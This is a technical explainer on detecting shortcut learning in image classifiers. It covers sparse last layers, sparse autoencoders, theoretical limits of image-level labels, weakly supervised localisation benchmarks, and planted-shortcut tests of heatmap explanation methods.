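One reason is that features overlap. If a hundred features each respond partly to a chest drain, the layer can rely heavily on drains without giving any one feature a large weight. A large positive weight on one feature can also cancel a large negative weight on a similar one, so both features look important even though together they have little effect.

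Wong and colleagues also showed people five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. People chose correctly 36% of the time with the original dense layer and 63% of the time with a sparse layer in its place. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

### The elastic net

A sparse layer has zero weights for most features. The usual way to get one is to keep the rest of the network fixed and refit the last layer with a penalty on its weights. The *elastic net* is a standard penalty for this. Let xᵢ be the list of features for image i, with each feature standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and let yᵢ be the label. The method chooses the weights β and a constant β₀ to minimise

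(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ·β)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + (1 − α) ½ Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

The first part is the average squared error over N images. Classifiers normally use a different error term with the same penalty. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between two terms.

The sum of absolute values is the *L1* term, and it produces the zeros. It pulls each weight towards zero with the same force, αλ, however small the weight is. A feature's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless the feature's covariance with the error left by the other features is larger than αλ.

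The sum of squares is the *L2* term. Its effect on a weight weakens as the weight shrinks, so it makes weights smaller without removing them. Its main use here is with correlated features. If two features are identical, the L1 term is the same however the weight is divided between them, while the L2 term is smallest when they share it equally. A pure L1 penalty tends to keep one of two similar features, and adding some L2 tends to keep both.

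Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so solvers fit the model at a series of values, from a penalty strong enough to make every weight zero to almost no penalty. This series of models is the *regularisation path*. Existing solvers could not handle a layer the size of ResNet-50's, so Wong and colleagues wrote one that computes the path in hours on a single graphics processor. From each path they took the sparsest model whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

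### How a sparse model can miss a shortcut

Suppose a network has just two features, a core feature that correlates 0.8 with the label and a shortcut that correlates 0.7. They correlate 0.75 with each other, as a lung edge and a drain might in a hospital archive. With everything standardised, the weights that minimise squared error without any penalty satisfy two equations:

- core + 0.75 × shortcut = 0.8
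- 0.75 × core + shortcut = 0.7

The solution has weights of about 0.63 on the core feature and 0.23 on the shortcut. This dense model therefore relies on the shortcut, because its output rises by about 0.23 if the drain feature rises by one standard deviation while the lung edge stays the same.

With a pure L1 penalty (α = 1) and λ = 0.5, the core feature fitted alone gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The shortcut's covariance with the remaining error is then 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, which is below 0.5, so its weight stays at zero. The shortcut gets a nonzero weight only when 0.7 − 0.75 × (0.8 − λ) exceeds λ, which happens when λ is below 0.4.

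| L1 penalty λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0 (dense model) | 0.63 | 0.23 |

An auditor who inspects the model at λ = 0.5 sees one feature, recognises it as the lung edge and finds nothing wrong, although the hospital's dense model still uses the drain. Comparing accuracy would not reveal this either, because the sparse model's output correlates 0.80 with the label and the dense model's 0.81. Any rule that picks the sparsest model with nearly the best accuracy will drop the shortcut here because it is nearly redundant.

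The L2 term helps reveal the shortcut. With the same λ of 0.5 split equally between the L1 and L2 terms, the core feature has a weight of 0.35 and the shortcut 0.15. Checking the whole regularization path also helps, since the drain appears as soon as λ drops below 0.4, though in a real network hundreds of other features may enter at around the same point. A more thorough solution is to deploy the sparse model itself, so that the audited model is the one in use. This lowers accuracy (from 74.0% to 72.2% for the ResNet-50), and the sparse model can still rely on a shortcut. If the shortcut had the correlation of 0.8 and the core feature 0.7, the same calculation would leave only the shortcut in the model.

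### Neurons that respond to several cues

The example assumed that one feature is the lung edge and the other is the drain. Individual neurons rarely correspond to a single thing like this. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The most common explanation, which some researchers dispute, is *superposition*: a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

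Shortcuts are another reason a single neuron can respond to more than one feature. If the drain and the lung edge nearly always appear together, a neuron that responds to both predicts the label about as well as one neuron for each would, so training does little to separate the two features.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured this mixing in CNNs and vision transformers. They used Waterbirds and a set of skin-lesion photographs from ISIC, in which nearly half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, have a coloured patch on the skin beside them. For each neuron in the layer before the output, they drew a Grad-CAM heatmap, kept its hottest area, and computed what share of that area fell on the shortcut (the patch, or the background behind the bird). The average over 50 training images is the neuron's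 *spurious score*, between 0 and 1. Computing the score requires an outline of the shortcut in every image, so the method suits research better than quick audits.

In ResNet-18, a small CNN, the scores on the skin images ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently marked the patch, and those below 0.2 consistently marked the lesion. Neurons in between marked one or the other depending on the image. Setting the weights of the high-scoring neurons to zero only raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%, which suggests that most of the model's reliance on the patch came from other parts of the network.

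The cues were harder to separate in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Its average score was 0.23 on the skin images and 0.14 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.40 and 0.45 for ResNet-18. Le and colleagues could not find a clear set of neurons devoted to the shortcut, and some attention heads that were processing part of a lesion also drew strongly on the patch.

The transformer's accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch was 16%, worse than the CNN's 37%, so its low scores do not mean that it relied less on the patch. Le and colleagues think the scores are low because each neuron's heatmap spreads over the whole image. That explanation fits a small patch better than it fits Waterbirds, where the background usually fills more of the image than the bird does and a spread-out heatmap should score high. Grad-CAM also behaves less predictably on transformers than on CNNs, which may account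 for some of the gap in scores.

Two further experiments on ResNet-18 showed how entangled the patch and cancer cues were. Refitting only the last layer on data balanced across the groups raised worst-group accuracy on the skin images from 37% to 71% and set 80% of the layer's weights to zero. But the average spurious score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39, so the new layer apparently worked by recombining mixed neurons rather than discarding those that responded to the patch. In the other experiment, the researchers searched for a smaller network inside the trained one, using data that excluded benign images with patches. The patch then made almost no difference to accuracy within either class, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, because the connections that carried the patch had also carried evidence of cancer.

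### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons mix cues, an auditor needs better units before making a short list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to supply them. In its usual form it has one hidden layer:

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the representation of an image or of one patch, and z is a much longer list of unit activations. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The columns of D are the *dictionary*, one direction dⱼ for each unit, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h as a weighted sum of those directions. Training minimises

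‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the *reconstruction loss*, and the second is again an L1 penalty, but on each image's activations instead of each class's weights. An elastic net limits how many features a class can use over all images, whereas an SAE can have thousands of units as long as each image activates only a few.

A *top-k* SAE drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. This controls sparsity directly and avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking the activations it keeps. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) used the L1 version on classifiers of skin lesions and birds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used the top-k version on chest radiographs, with k = 64 and 12,288 units for a representation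 of 768 numbers.

The training uses neither labels nor the classifier's output, so a unit for chest drains is evidence that the classifier encodes them, but not that it relies on them.

Dictionary size matters more for finding shortcuts than for most other uses. Suppose the network represents the lung edge and the drain as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary has only one unit for both. In the toy archive, 450 radiographs show both cues, 50 show only the edge and 50 show only the drain. A unit for the edge alone leaves a squared error of 1 on each of the 500 radiographs with a drain, for a total of 500. A unit that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the 450 radiographs with both cues perfectly and leaves a squared error of ½ on each of the other 100, for a total of 50. Reconstruction loss therefore strongly favours a unit that combines the two cues.

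Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found this behaviour in small simulations and named it in *Feature Hedging*. When one feature occurred only together with another, a single-unit SAE mixed the two, and raising the L1 penalty didn't help. When the features were only weakly correlated, a strong enough penalty separated them, and so did giving the SAE enough units for both. In SAEs trained on a language model, they measured much more hedging at 4,096 units and below than at larger sizes, but some remained at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

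Large dictionaries have a different fault, called *feature absorption*. A unit for tubes in general may be inactive whenever a more specific unit for chest drains is active, so it misses the tubes that matter. An auditor who examined only the general unit would underestimate how often the network detects a tube.

### Ranking the units

Twelve thousand units are no easier to read than two thousand neurons, so the auditor still needs to choose which to inspect. Researchers have used three kinds of information to choose.

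Ahsan and colleagues mark a small set of images 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if it isn't. They compute the correlation between these marks and each unit's activation, then rank the units from most to least strongly correlated. With 25 to 200 annotated images for each combination of label and shortcut, muting the top 1% of units in this ranking raised worst-group accuracy.

The composition of the annotated set matters a great deal. In the toy archive, a unit that detected collapsed lungs perfectly and ignored drains would still have a correlation of 0.8 with the drain marks, because 450 of the 500 collapses have drains. In a set with equal numbers from all four groups, the correlation would be 0. Annotating images from just one class also removes the problem. Ahsan and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as a balanced set in most of their tests, which makes it practical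 for diseases where one of the groups is very rare.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler rule for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The rule selects every unit whose average activation on images with the shortcut exceeds its average on images without it by some threshold. The researchers split the training data only by the shortcut, so a unit for the label could pass the threshold just because the label and the shortcut are correlated. They chose the threshold by trying many values and checking how each affected the groups, which also requires annotations.

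Fel, Kowal and colleagues used image-level labels to select features, keeping the 120 units that best separated radiographs with pneumothorax from those without. An auditor always has these labels, and no one needs to suspect a particular cue. But the ranking favors any feature that correlates with the label, so units for the lung edge and the drain both belong on the list. In their training data, 576 radiographs had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 had neither, so the labels could not distinguish a perfect drain unit from a perfect pneumothorax unit.

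This ranking also doesn't take the classifier into account. If the SAE was trained on the layer just before a linear output with weights w, an auditor can fix this by ranking units by zⱼ(w·dⱼ), the amount unit j adds to the score. Class activation maps use an equivalent calculation. The sum of these products matches the real score only as closely as ĥ matches h, so the ranking misses any part of the representation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

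**Judgement by a person or a language model.** A person or a language model has to decide what each unit responds to and whether that is part of the label's meaning. *BlueGlass* (2025) trained an SAE on a network that finds objects in photographs, collected the 64 image regions that activated each unit most, and had a person describe what those regions had in common. One unit responded strongly to regions containing hands, which the paper treats as a spurious cue.

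Fel, Kowal and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to select units. It described each of their 120 units and scored it from 0 to 10 under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the score measured how clearly the unit marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 units scored at least 8. Under the second, it measured how far the unit marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax, and 38 units scored at least 8. These 38 again included units that marked drains, as well as heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image by portable machines, and the image's black border.

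The researchers then used the chosen units to sort radiographs into likely drain and likely no drain, and computed the directions in the representation that separated the two sets. The span of eight of these directions contained about 98% of the length of the direction computed separately from real drain annotations, so the language model had identified the drain feature without being given any drain labels.

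The search was only partly blind, however. The broader instructions told the model to look for medical equipment, which is a strong hint for pneumothorax. The researchers also used drain labels, since they sorted radiographs from a set they had already balanced by drain status. The result is good evidence that a language model can pick out a well-known shortcut from a list of 120 units, but weaker evidence that it can find a shortcut no textbook describes.

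A unit can also have a sensible description without being something that training discovered in the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs for language models whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of how well a plain-language description fits a unit, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

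### Whether the same units come back

SAE training starts from random numbers, set by a *seed*, so whether an audit finds a drain unit may depend on the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the seed. It paired up their units and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. With about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With about 33,000 units on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model, 42% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's units appeared in no other run, and many of these were easy to interpret. An auditor who trains one SAE is therefore likely to miss some units that another run would have found.

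Later studies are more encouraging, at least for well-chosen settings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached an average match of 0.80 between top-k dictionaries. This figure measures similarity rather than a share of units, so it isn't comparable with the 30%. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a unit reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, though most units reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability depends heavily on k, with about 64% of units stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

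Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable than top-k ones, while Song and colleagues found the opposite, and the conflict remains unresolved. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that such comparisons depend on what varies between runs and which units researchers count.

The evidence from image networks is thinner and less encouraging. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained top-k SAEs on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer. Even when directions from different runs were paired as well as possible, their average cosine similarity was only about 0.5. The paper proposed forcing each direction to be a blend of real data points, and reported much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung showed that this agreement arose because every run began with an identical dictionary. When they started the runs from different random dictionaries,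 on a small language model, the constrained SAEs ended up further apart than ordinary top-k ones, with average distances of about 0.35 and 0.17 respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the units that did not reappear from run to run spanned much the same region of the representation each time. Different runs seem to divide that region in different ways. This may be the most useful of these findings for shortcut hunting, because it favours auditing a handful of related directions together, as with the eight directions for drains, over relying on any single "drain unit".

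### What the dictionary leaves out

A unit can also be missing from every run. Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial representations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE they trained reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance. But three types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the top-k type recovered 43%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

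An SAE would probably learn a unit for drains because they appear in about half the toy archive. It probably wouldn't learn one for a mark that one clinic's scanner leaves on a few images in ten thousand, even if the classifier had learned to use that mark.

Good reconstruction does not rule out gaps like these. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) trained SAEs on two networks for medical images. The best sparse units recovered 90% and 93% of the original representations' performance at recognising anatomy, so some information was lost. The researchers also trained SAEs on a network with random weights. Some of these reconstructed its representations just as accurately, but their units had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 on the same tasks, compared with about 0.91 for the original representations of the trained networks.

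## Theory: what image-level labels cannot settle

Heatmaps and ranked feature lists can miss a shortcut for practical reasons, such as a coarse map or a dictionary with too few units. Even with unlimited data and none of these problems, a learner cannot always separate an object from its background using image-level labels alone. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*.

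### The premises and the proof

The proof treats an image as a bag of patches, and its premises favour the learner:

1. Every patch carries one cue from a finite list, such as duck's head, duck's feet, water or sky. The cue captures everything that matters about the patch.
2. Each cue belongs either to the object or to the background.
3. The learner knows the exact probability of the image label given each cue, s(m) = P(Y = 1 | M = m), so it has no estimation error.
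4. The learner marks a patch as part of the object if its score s is at least τ, with the same threshold τ for every patch.

Under these premises, some threshold marks exactly the object patches if and only if every object cue scores at least as high as every background cue.

If every object cue scores higher than every background cue, the learner can set τ to the lowest object-cue score, and every background cue falls below it. Conversely, if some threshold τ marks exactly the object, every object cue scores at least τ and every background cue scores less than τ, so the object cues all score higher. A tie between an object cue and a background cue would also prevent the learner from marking exactly the object, because a threshold puts equal scores on the same side. Choe and colleagues exclude ties by assuming that scores vary continuously.

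The result applies to class activation maps (CAMs) because Choe and colleagues interpret a CAM as a patch classifier whose normalised scores approximate these probabilities. They conclude that no weakly supervised localisation method can succeed when the order is wrong, but their proof covers only methods that threshold s. A method with other information, such as what objects usually look like, could do better.

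### Feet and water

Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with ducks. Suppose patches from a photograph collection have these invented counts:

| Cue | Part of the duck? | Patches in duck photographs | Patches in other photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | 600 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Water | No | 3,000 | 150 | 0.95 |
| Feet | Yes | 200 | 20 | 0.91 |
| Grass | No | 400 | 1,600 | 0.20 |

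In the duck photographs, a threshold of 0.97 marks only the head, 0.93 marks the head and the water, and 0.90 marks the head, the water and the feet. The best threshold marks only the head and gets 200 of the 4,200 patches wrong. Lowering it enough to mark the feet would add 3,000 errors, because the water would be marked too. This may be one reason why class activation maps often cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

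Two changes to the data can each fix this. One is to add photographs of water without ducks. If this raises the number of water patches outside duck photographs from 150 to 1,500, the score for water falls to 3,000/4,500 = 0.67, and a threshold of 0.8 marks only the head and the feet. The other is to add duck photographs that show the feet. Raising the number of foot patches from 200 to 500 brings their score to 0.96, just above the score for water.

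The problem comes from how much more often a cue appears with the label than without it, not from the amount of water. That ratio was 10 to 1 for feet and 20 to 1 for water, and the extra photographs cut the ratio for water to 2 to 1. Water still outnumbers feet 15 to 1 in the duck photographs after the first fix.

The example also depends on the 20 patches showing feet in other photographs. Under the strict multiple-instance rule, an image is positive whenever it contains an object patch, so no object cue could appear in a negative image and every object cue would score 1. A background cue could then tie with an object cue but never beat it. The background cue can score higher only when the rule fails, for example because geese have similar feet or because an annotator overlooked a duck. Both are common in real collections.

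Whoever repairs the data also has to know that water is not part of a duck. Choosing the threshold takes the same knowledge, because after the first fix a threshold of 0.8 gives the right answer but 0.5 would include the water again.

### From background to shortcut

Choe and colleagues' proof is about finding objects, but it also applies to auditing classifiers, because the only fact it uses about objects is that each cue is either in the group to be marked or outside it. When that group is the core features rather than the parts of an object, ranking cues by how well they predict the label separates core features from shortcuts only if every core feature predicts better than every shortcut. For example, if a chest drain (a shortcut) predicts pneumothorax better than a faint lung edge (a core feature), the drain will rank higher.

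A more general argument does not depend on thresholds. Suppose two teams have the same photographs with the same positive and negative labels. The first team wants a duck detector, and the second wants a detector of duck habitat, for which water is a core feature rather than a shortcut. Any procedure that uses only the photographs and labels will give both teams the same answer about whether water is a shortcut, so it must be wrong for one of them. Image-level labels alone can therefore show that a cue is predictive, but not that it is spurious.

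Counterexamples in the data do not settle whether a cue is spurious. The toy archive's negative images with drains show that a drain is not sufficient for a positive label, but many core features are also insufficient on their own. The same test would reject the duck's feet, which also appear in negative images. A cue can also be redundant without being spurious. The feet are part of the duck, even though they may add almost no information beyond the head.

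Formal definitions of a shortcut also depend on information that the training data lack. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, but carries no such extra information during deployment. Training labels are relevant only to the first condition.

*FiLoRA* (2026) provides some evidence that the difficulty arises in practice. It measured how much information each group of features carried about the label and found that several of the most informative groups were mainly spurious. The classes were about as easy to tell apart after removing all the spurious features as after removing all the core ones.

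Fel and colleagues' ranking of sparse-autoencoder units has the same limit, so they had to use a language model's outside knowledge to judge which units were shortcuts.

### When the shortcut and the label always coincide

The problem is worst when the shortcut matches the label in every image. Suppose the toy archive lost its 100 mismatched radiographs, leaving 450 with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 450 with neither. A perfect lung-edge rule and a perfect drain rule would give the same answer for every image, so they would have the same error on any training or test set drawn from the archive. Adding more radiographs of the same kind would not change this. Which cue a network used would depend on which was easier for it to learn.

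This follows directly from the two rules agreeing and needs no assumptions about the network. Under the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, the drain would not count as spurious here, because it adds no information about the label beyond what the lung edge provides. Fel and colleagues' training set had the same problem.

Only mismatched images can separate the two rules, so the number of mismatches matters more than the size of the archive. If a fraction ε of cases are mismatched, the probability that N randomly chosen radiographs include none is (1 − ε)ᴺ. With one mismatch per 1,000 cases, that probability is 37% for 1,000 radiographs and 0.7% for 5,000. Mismatches that do appear may be hard to use because they look like labelling errors, which would be ten times as common if annotators mislabelled one radiograph in 100.

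Knowing where each image came from can help distinguish a stable cue from a shortcut. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives a numerical example that can be adapted to hospitals. Suppose the lung-edge cue disagrees with the label in 20% of radiographs at each of two hospitals, while the drain disagrees in 10% at the first and 30% at the second. An analyst who knows which hospital supplied each image can see that the lung edge is the stable cue. If the hospitals contribute equally and the analyst pools the images without recording their source, both cues disagree with the label in 20% of images, so these rates no longer distinguish them.

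Some methods try to infer the missing source labels. *ZIN* (2022) shows that, under its assumptions, these methods cannot identify all the features with a stable relation to the label if their only extra information is a code that preserves the label, the input and label together, or the example's position in the dataset. Such a code adds no information to the data the methods already have.

Real source labels are not always enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that recovering the stable features is statistically impossible when the sources are not diverse enough. Its main condition for recovery is that every direction in which the spurious features can vary must show up in some difference between sources. For instance, comparing two hospitals that use drains differently could reveal the drain, but not a printed marker that both add to the same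 kind of image. A feature can also be stable across sources without being a core feature, as with identity words in toxicity filters.

These limits concern what an auditor can learn from labels about a cue's meaning. The auditor can still alter the cue to test whether the classifier relies on it.

### Contrails and chimneys

Researchers in weakly supervised segmentation run into this problem often. They want to label every pixel of an image but have only image-level labels, so they usually turn class activation maps into rough outlines and train a second network on those. If the map covers the wrong thing, the second network learns the wrong outline.

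*Learning to Detour* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PASCAL VOC 2012, using a classifier trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the classifier's map highlighted the sky, especially the contrail. Contrails are a plausible cue because they usually come from aeroplanes, but they are not part of the aeroplane.

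Kwon and colleagues also report that sky appears in 23% of the aeroplane images, grass in 22% of the sheep images and water in 18% of the boat images. These figures don't show whether the order of scores is wrong, because they measure how many of an object's images contain the background, whereas the proof by Choe and colleagues concerns the share of sky or contrail patches that come from aeroplane images. A contrail might appear in only one aeroplane photograph in ten and still be one of the best predictors of an aeroplane, if it almost never appears in other photographs.

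Their remedy is similar to adding images of water without ducks, but it works on the network's internal features. It splits each image's features into an object part and a background part, then combines the object part of one image with the background part of another, which in effect gives the classifier aeroplanes over grass. On the training images, this raised the average overlap between the maps and the true outlines from 48.3% to 52.4%. For aeroplanes photographed with sky, the overlap rose from 83.7% to 87.3%.

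The split itself relies on image-level labels, however. Training pushes the background part to predict no class, and a contrail predicts aeroplanes well, so the contrail could easily end up in the object part. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty separating some attributes. Their method had the lowest share of the classifier's attribution on the background for all five object–background pairs they tested. This is evidence of less reliance on the background in general, but they did not report erasing a contrail to see whether the "aeroplane" score fell.

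Factory smoke is a harder case because it nearly always appears with a chimney. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization*, Zhang and Hsu (2025) trained classifiers to detect industrial smoke, which regulators need to monitor for public health. The classifiers were highly accurate, but their maps often covered chimneys or other background instead of smoke. Zhang and Hsu warn that the usual methods for refining the outlines make this worse, because they expand whatever regions are already marked.

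Zhang and Hsu noticed that a CNN's maps tended to stay on the smoke while a vision transformer's spread to the surroundings, and they trained the two networks to agree. Disagreement between two networks is a warning sign that needs no location labels, but it doesn't show which network is right. Zhang and Hsu could tell because they knew what smoke looks like. If both networks had used the chimney as a cue, there would have been no disagreement.

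### What happened to the localisation benchmark

Choe and colleagues also checked whether newer methods had overcome the problem in practice. Five methods published after CAM tried to make the maps cover more of each object, and the best reported accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs rose from 49.4% to 62.3%. But their developers had tuned them with differing amounts of location labels, sometimes on the test images themselves.

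The longer version of the paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), compares the methods after tuning each one on the same small set of images with location labels, separate from the test images, and trying 30 randomly chosen settings for each. Across three datasets and three network architectures, CAM averaged 64.5, and the five later methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points less. A blob placed in the centre of every image scored 50.5.

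The researchers then trained a simple network directly on the location labels that the other methods had used only for tuning. With 5 to 25 labelled images per class, depending on the dataset, the network averaged 72.3. One labelled image per class was enough to beat CAM on two of the datasets, and three were enough on ImageNet.

Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion on a new collection of animal photographs in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*. CAM scored 60.2, five later methods scored 55.3 to 60.7, and a detector trained on 25 boxes per species scored 83.6. Training on broader categories than species raised CAM's score by up to 5.1 points, more than any of the five later methods did.

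At the broadest level Cole and colleagues tried, however, the classifier was excellent at naming the category but poor at locating the animal. They suggest that it had switched to using general properties of the scene, such as land versus water. If so, the choice of label changed which cues were most predictive, as it would in the duck example.

These results are now partly out of date. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that newer transformer-based methods clearly beat CAM when boxes are available for tuning. The best located 92.1% of the birds and 70.1% of the ImageNet objects, compared with 70.4% and 64.1% for CAM. Training a network directly on the few boxes gave 94.0% and 68.7%, so this approach is still competitive but no longer always better.

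In the same study, when the researchers chose the CAM network by its classification accuracy on held-out images instead of by hand-drawn boxes, its localisation score on the birds fell from about 70% to 29%. Localisation was best early in training, then got worse while classification kept improving. Boxes proposed automatically by pretrained models worked almost as well as hand-drawn ones for choosing a network, but using those models adds outside information about what objects look like.

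Son, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, tested a safety-relevant task, finding small drones in thermal video, using networks trained only on whether each frame contained a drone. Most of the training frames came in pairs from the same video, one with a drone and one without, so the networks had many examples of the background alone. An ensemble of three networks placed its strongest response within 16 pixels of the drone in 56.6% of frames. A standard detector trained on bounding boxes averaged 71.5%.

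The network's accuracy depended on its training footage. An ensemble trained on a different thermal dataset found the drone in only 35.4% of the same frames. Son and colleagues also made a small use of location labels in the design, choosing which layer of the network to read from preliminary tests with boxes. One layer located drones better, but another classified frames better.

The highest scores now come from networks that learned about objects in earlier training. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) trains only a small module on top of a frozen DINOv2, which had learned its features from 142 million unlabeled images. It located 98.5% of the birds and 77.9% of the ImageNet objects, and on OpenImages it scored 73.3 for marking the right pixels, compared with 58.0 for CAM. These results don't contradict the proof, because the frozen features contain information that the image-level labels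 do not.

Context still causes errors, as in photographs of basketballs, skis and pots, where the map covers large parts of the surroundings. The better scores are also less useful to an auditor than they appear, because *TriLite* locates the object with one branch of the network and classifies it with another. The map can therefore mark a basketball accurately while the classifier uses the court.

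## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Image-level labels don't show whether a cue is spurious, and when a saliency map highlights the background, either the map or the classifier may be at fault. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a shortcut. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a classifier, confirm that it relies on the mark, and then test whether an audit finds it. They can also train a second classifier on unmarked images to see how often the audit reports a shortcut that isn't there. Someone auditing a hospital's classifier doesn't know in advance whether it uses a shortcut and has no version trained without the shortcut to compare it with.

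### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this design to test whether explanation methods help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the radiograph.

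The researchers trained models to sort hand radiographs (12,282 for training) into five stages from infancy to after puberty, grade knee radiographs (5,778 for training) for arthritis, and classify photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class, such as the pre-puberty stage for the hands. The researchers used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and trained five models with different random starts for each setting.

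To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they computed the model's *spurious score* for that cue. They took images without the cue that the model had assigned to classes other than the cue's, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to the cue's class. For example, if a model puts 100 untagged hands in age groups other than pre-puberty, and 90 of them move to pre-puberty once the tag is added, its score is 0.9. They labeled a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

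This is a good check because it measures reliance directly, by changing the input. But the cut-offs exclude models that rely on the shortcut only partly. A model that changed its prediction on 40% of the images would belong to neither group, and many real shortcuts probably have a partial effect like this. The melanoma classifier, for example, relied only partly on red colouring.

### What the heatmaps showed

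Adebayo and colleagues tested four pixel-level methods: input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared pairs of heatmaps using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, and they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The study has three main measures:

- The *known-signal* measure compares a spurious model's heatmap, for an image containing the cue, with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score means that the method finds a cue when it is in the picture.
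- The *cause-for-concern* measure uses images without the cue and compares the spurious model's heatmap with a normal model's. A high score means that the maps look alike, so nothing in them would warn an auditor who has only clean images.
- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two models' heatmaps for an image with the cue. A high score means that the map looks much the same whether or not the model uses the cue.

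These are the scores for the hand radiographs:

| Measure | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The clearest result is the difference between the tag and the blur. All four methods marked the tag on the hands reasonably well, but none scored above 0.35 for the blur on any of the three collections, even though the experimenters knew it was there and the models demonstrably relied on it.

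The false alarms are more worrying for an auditor. In a variant of the third measure, Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' heatmaps with the ideal map of the tag. These models ignored the tag, so the scores should have been low, but they ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog photographs, input gradients scored 0.76 for models that ignored the tag and 0.71 for models that relied on it.

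The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded from them that heatmaps of clean images don't reveal an unknown tag or stripe. Yet for three of the four methods the tag scores were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule, so the spurious and normal models' maps did differ. An auditor with only one model can't see such a difference. It is also unclear whether the tag caused it, because two normal models with different random starts would produce somewhat different maps, and none of the measures compares two normal models.

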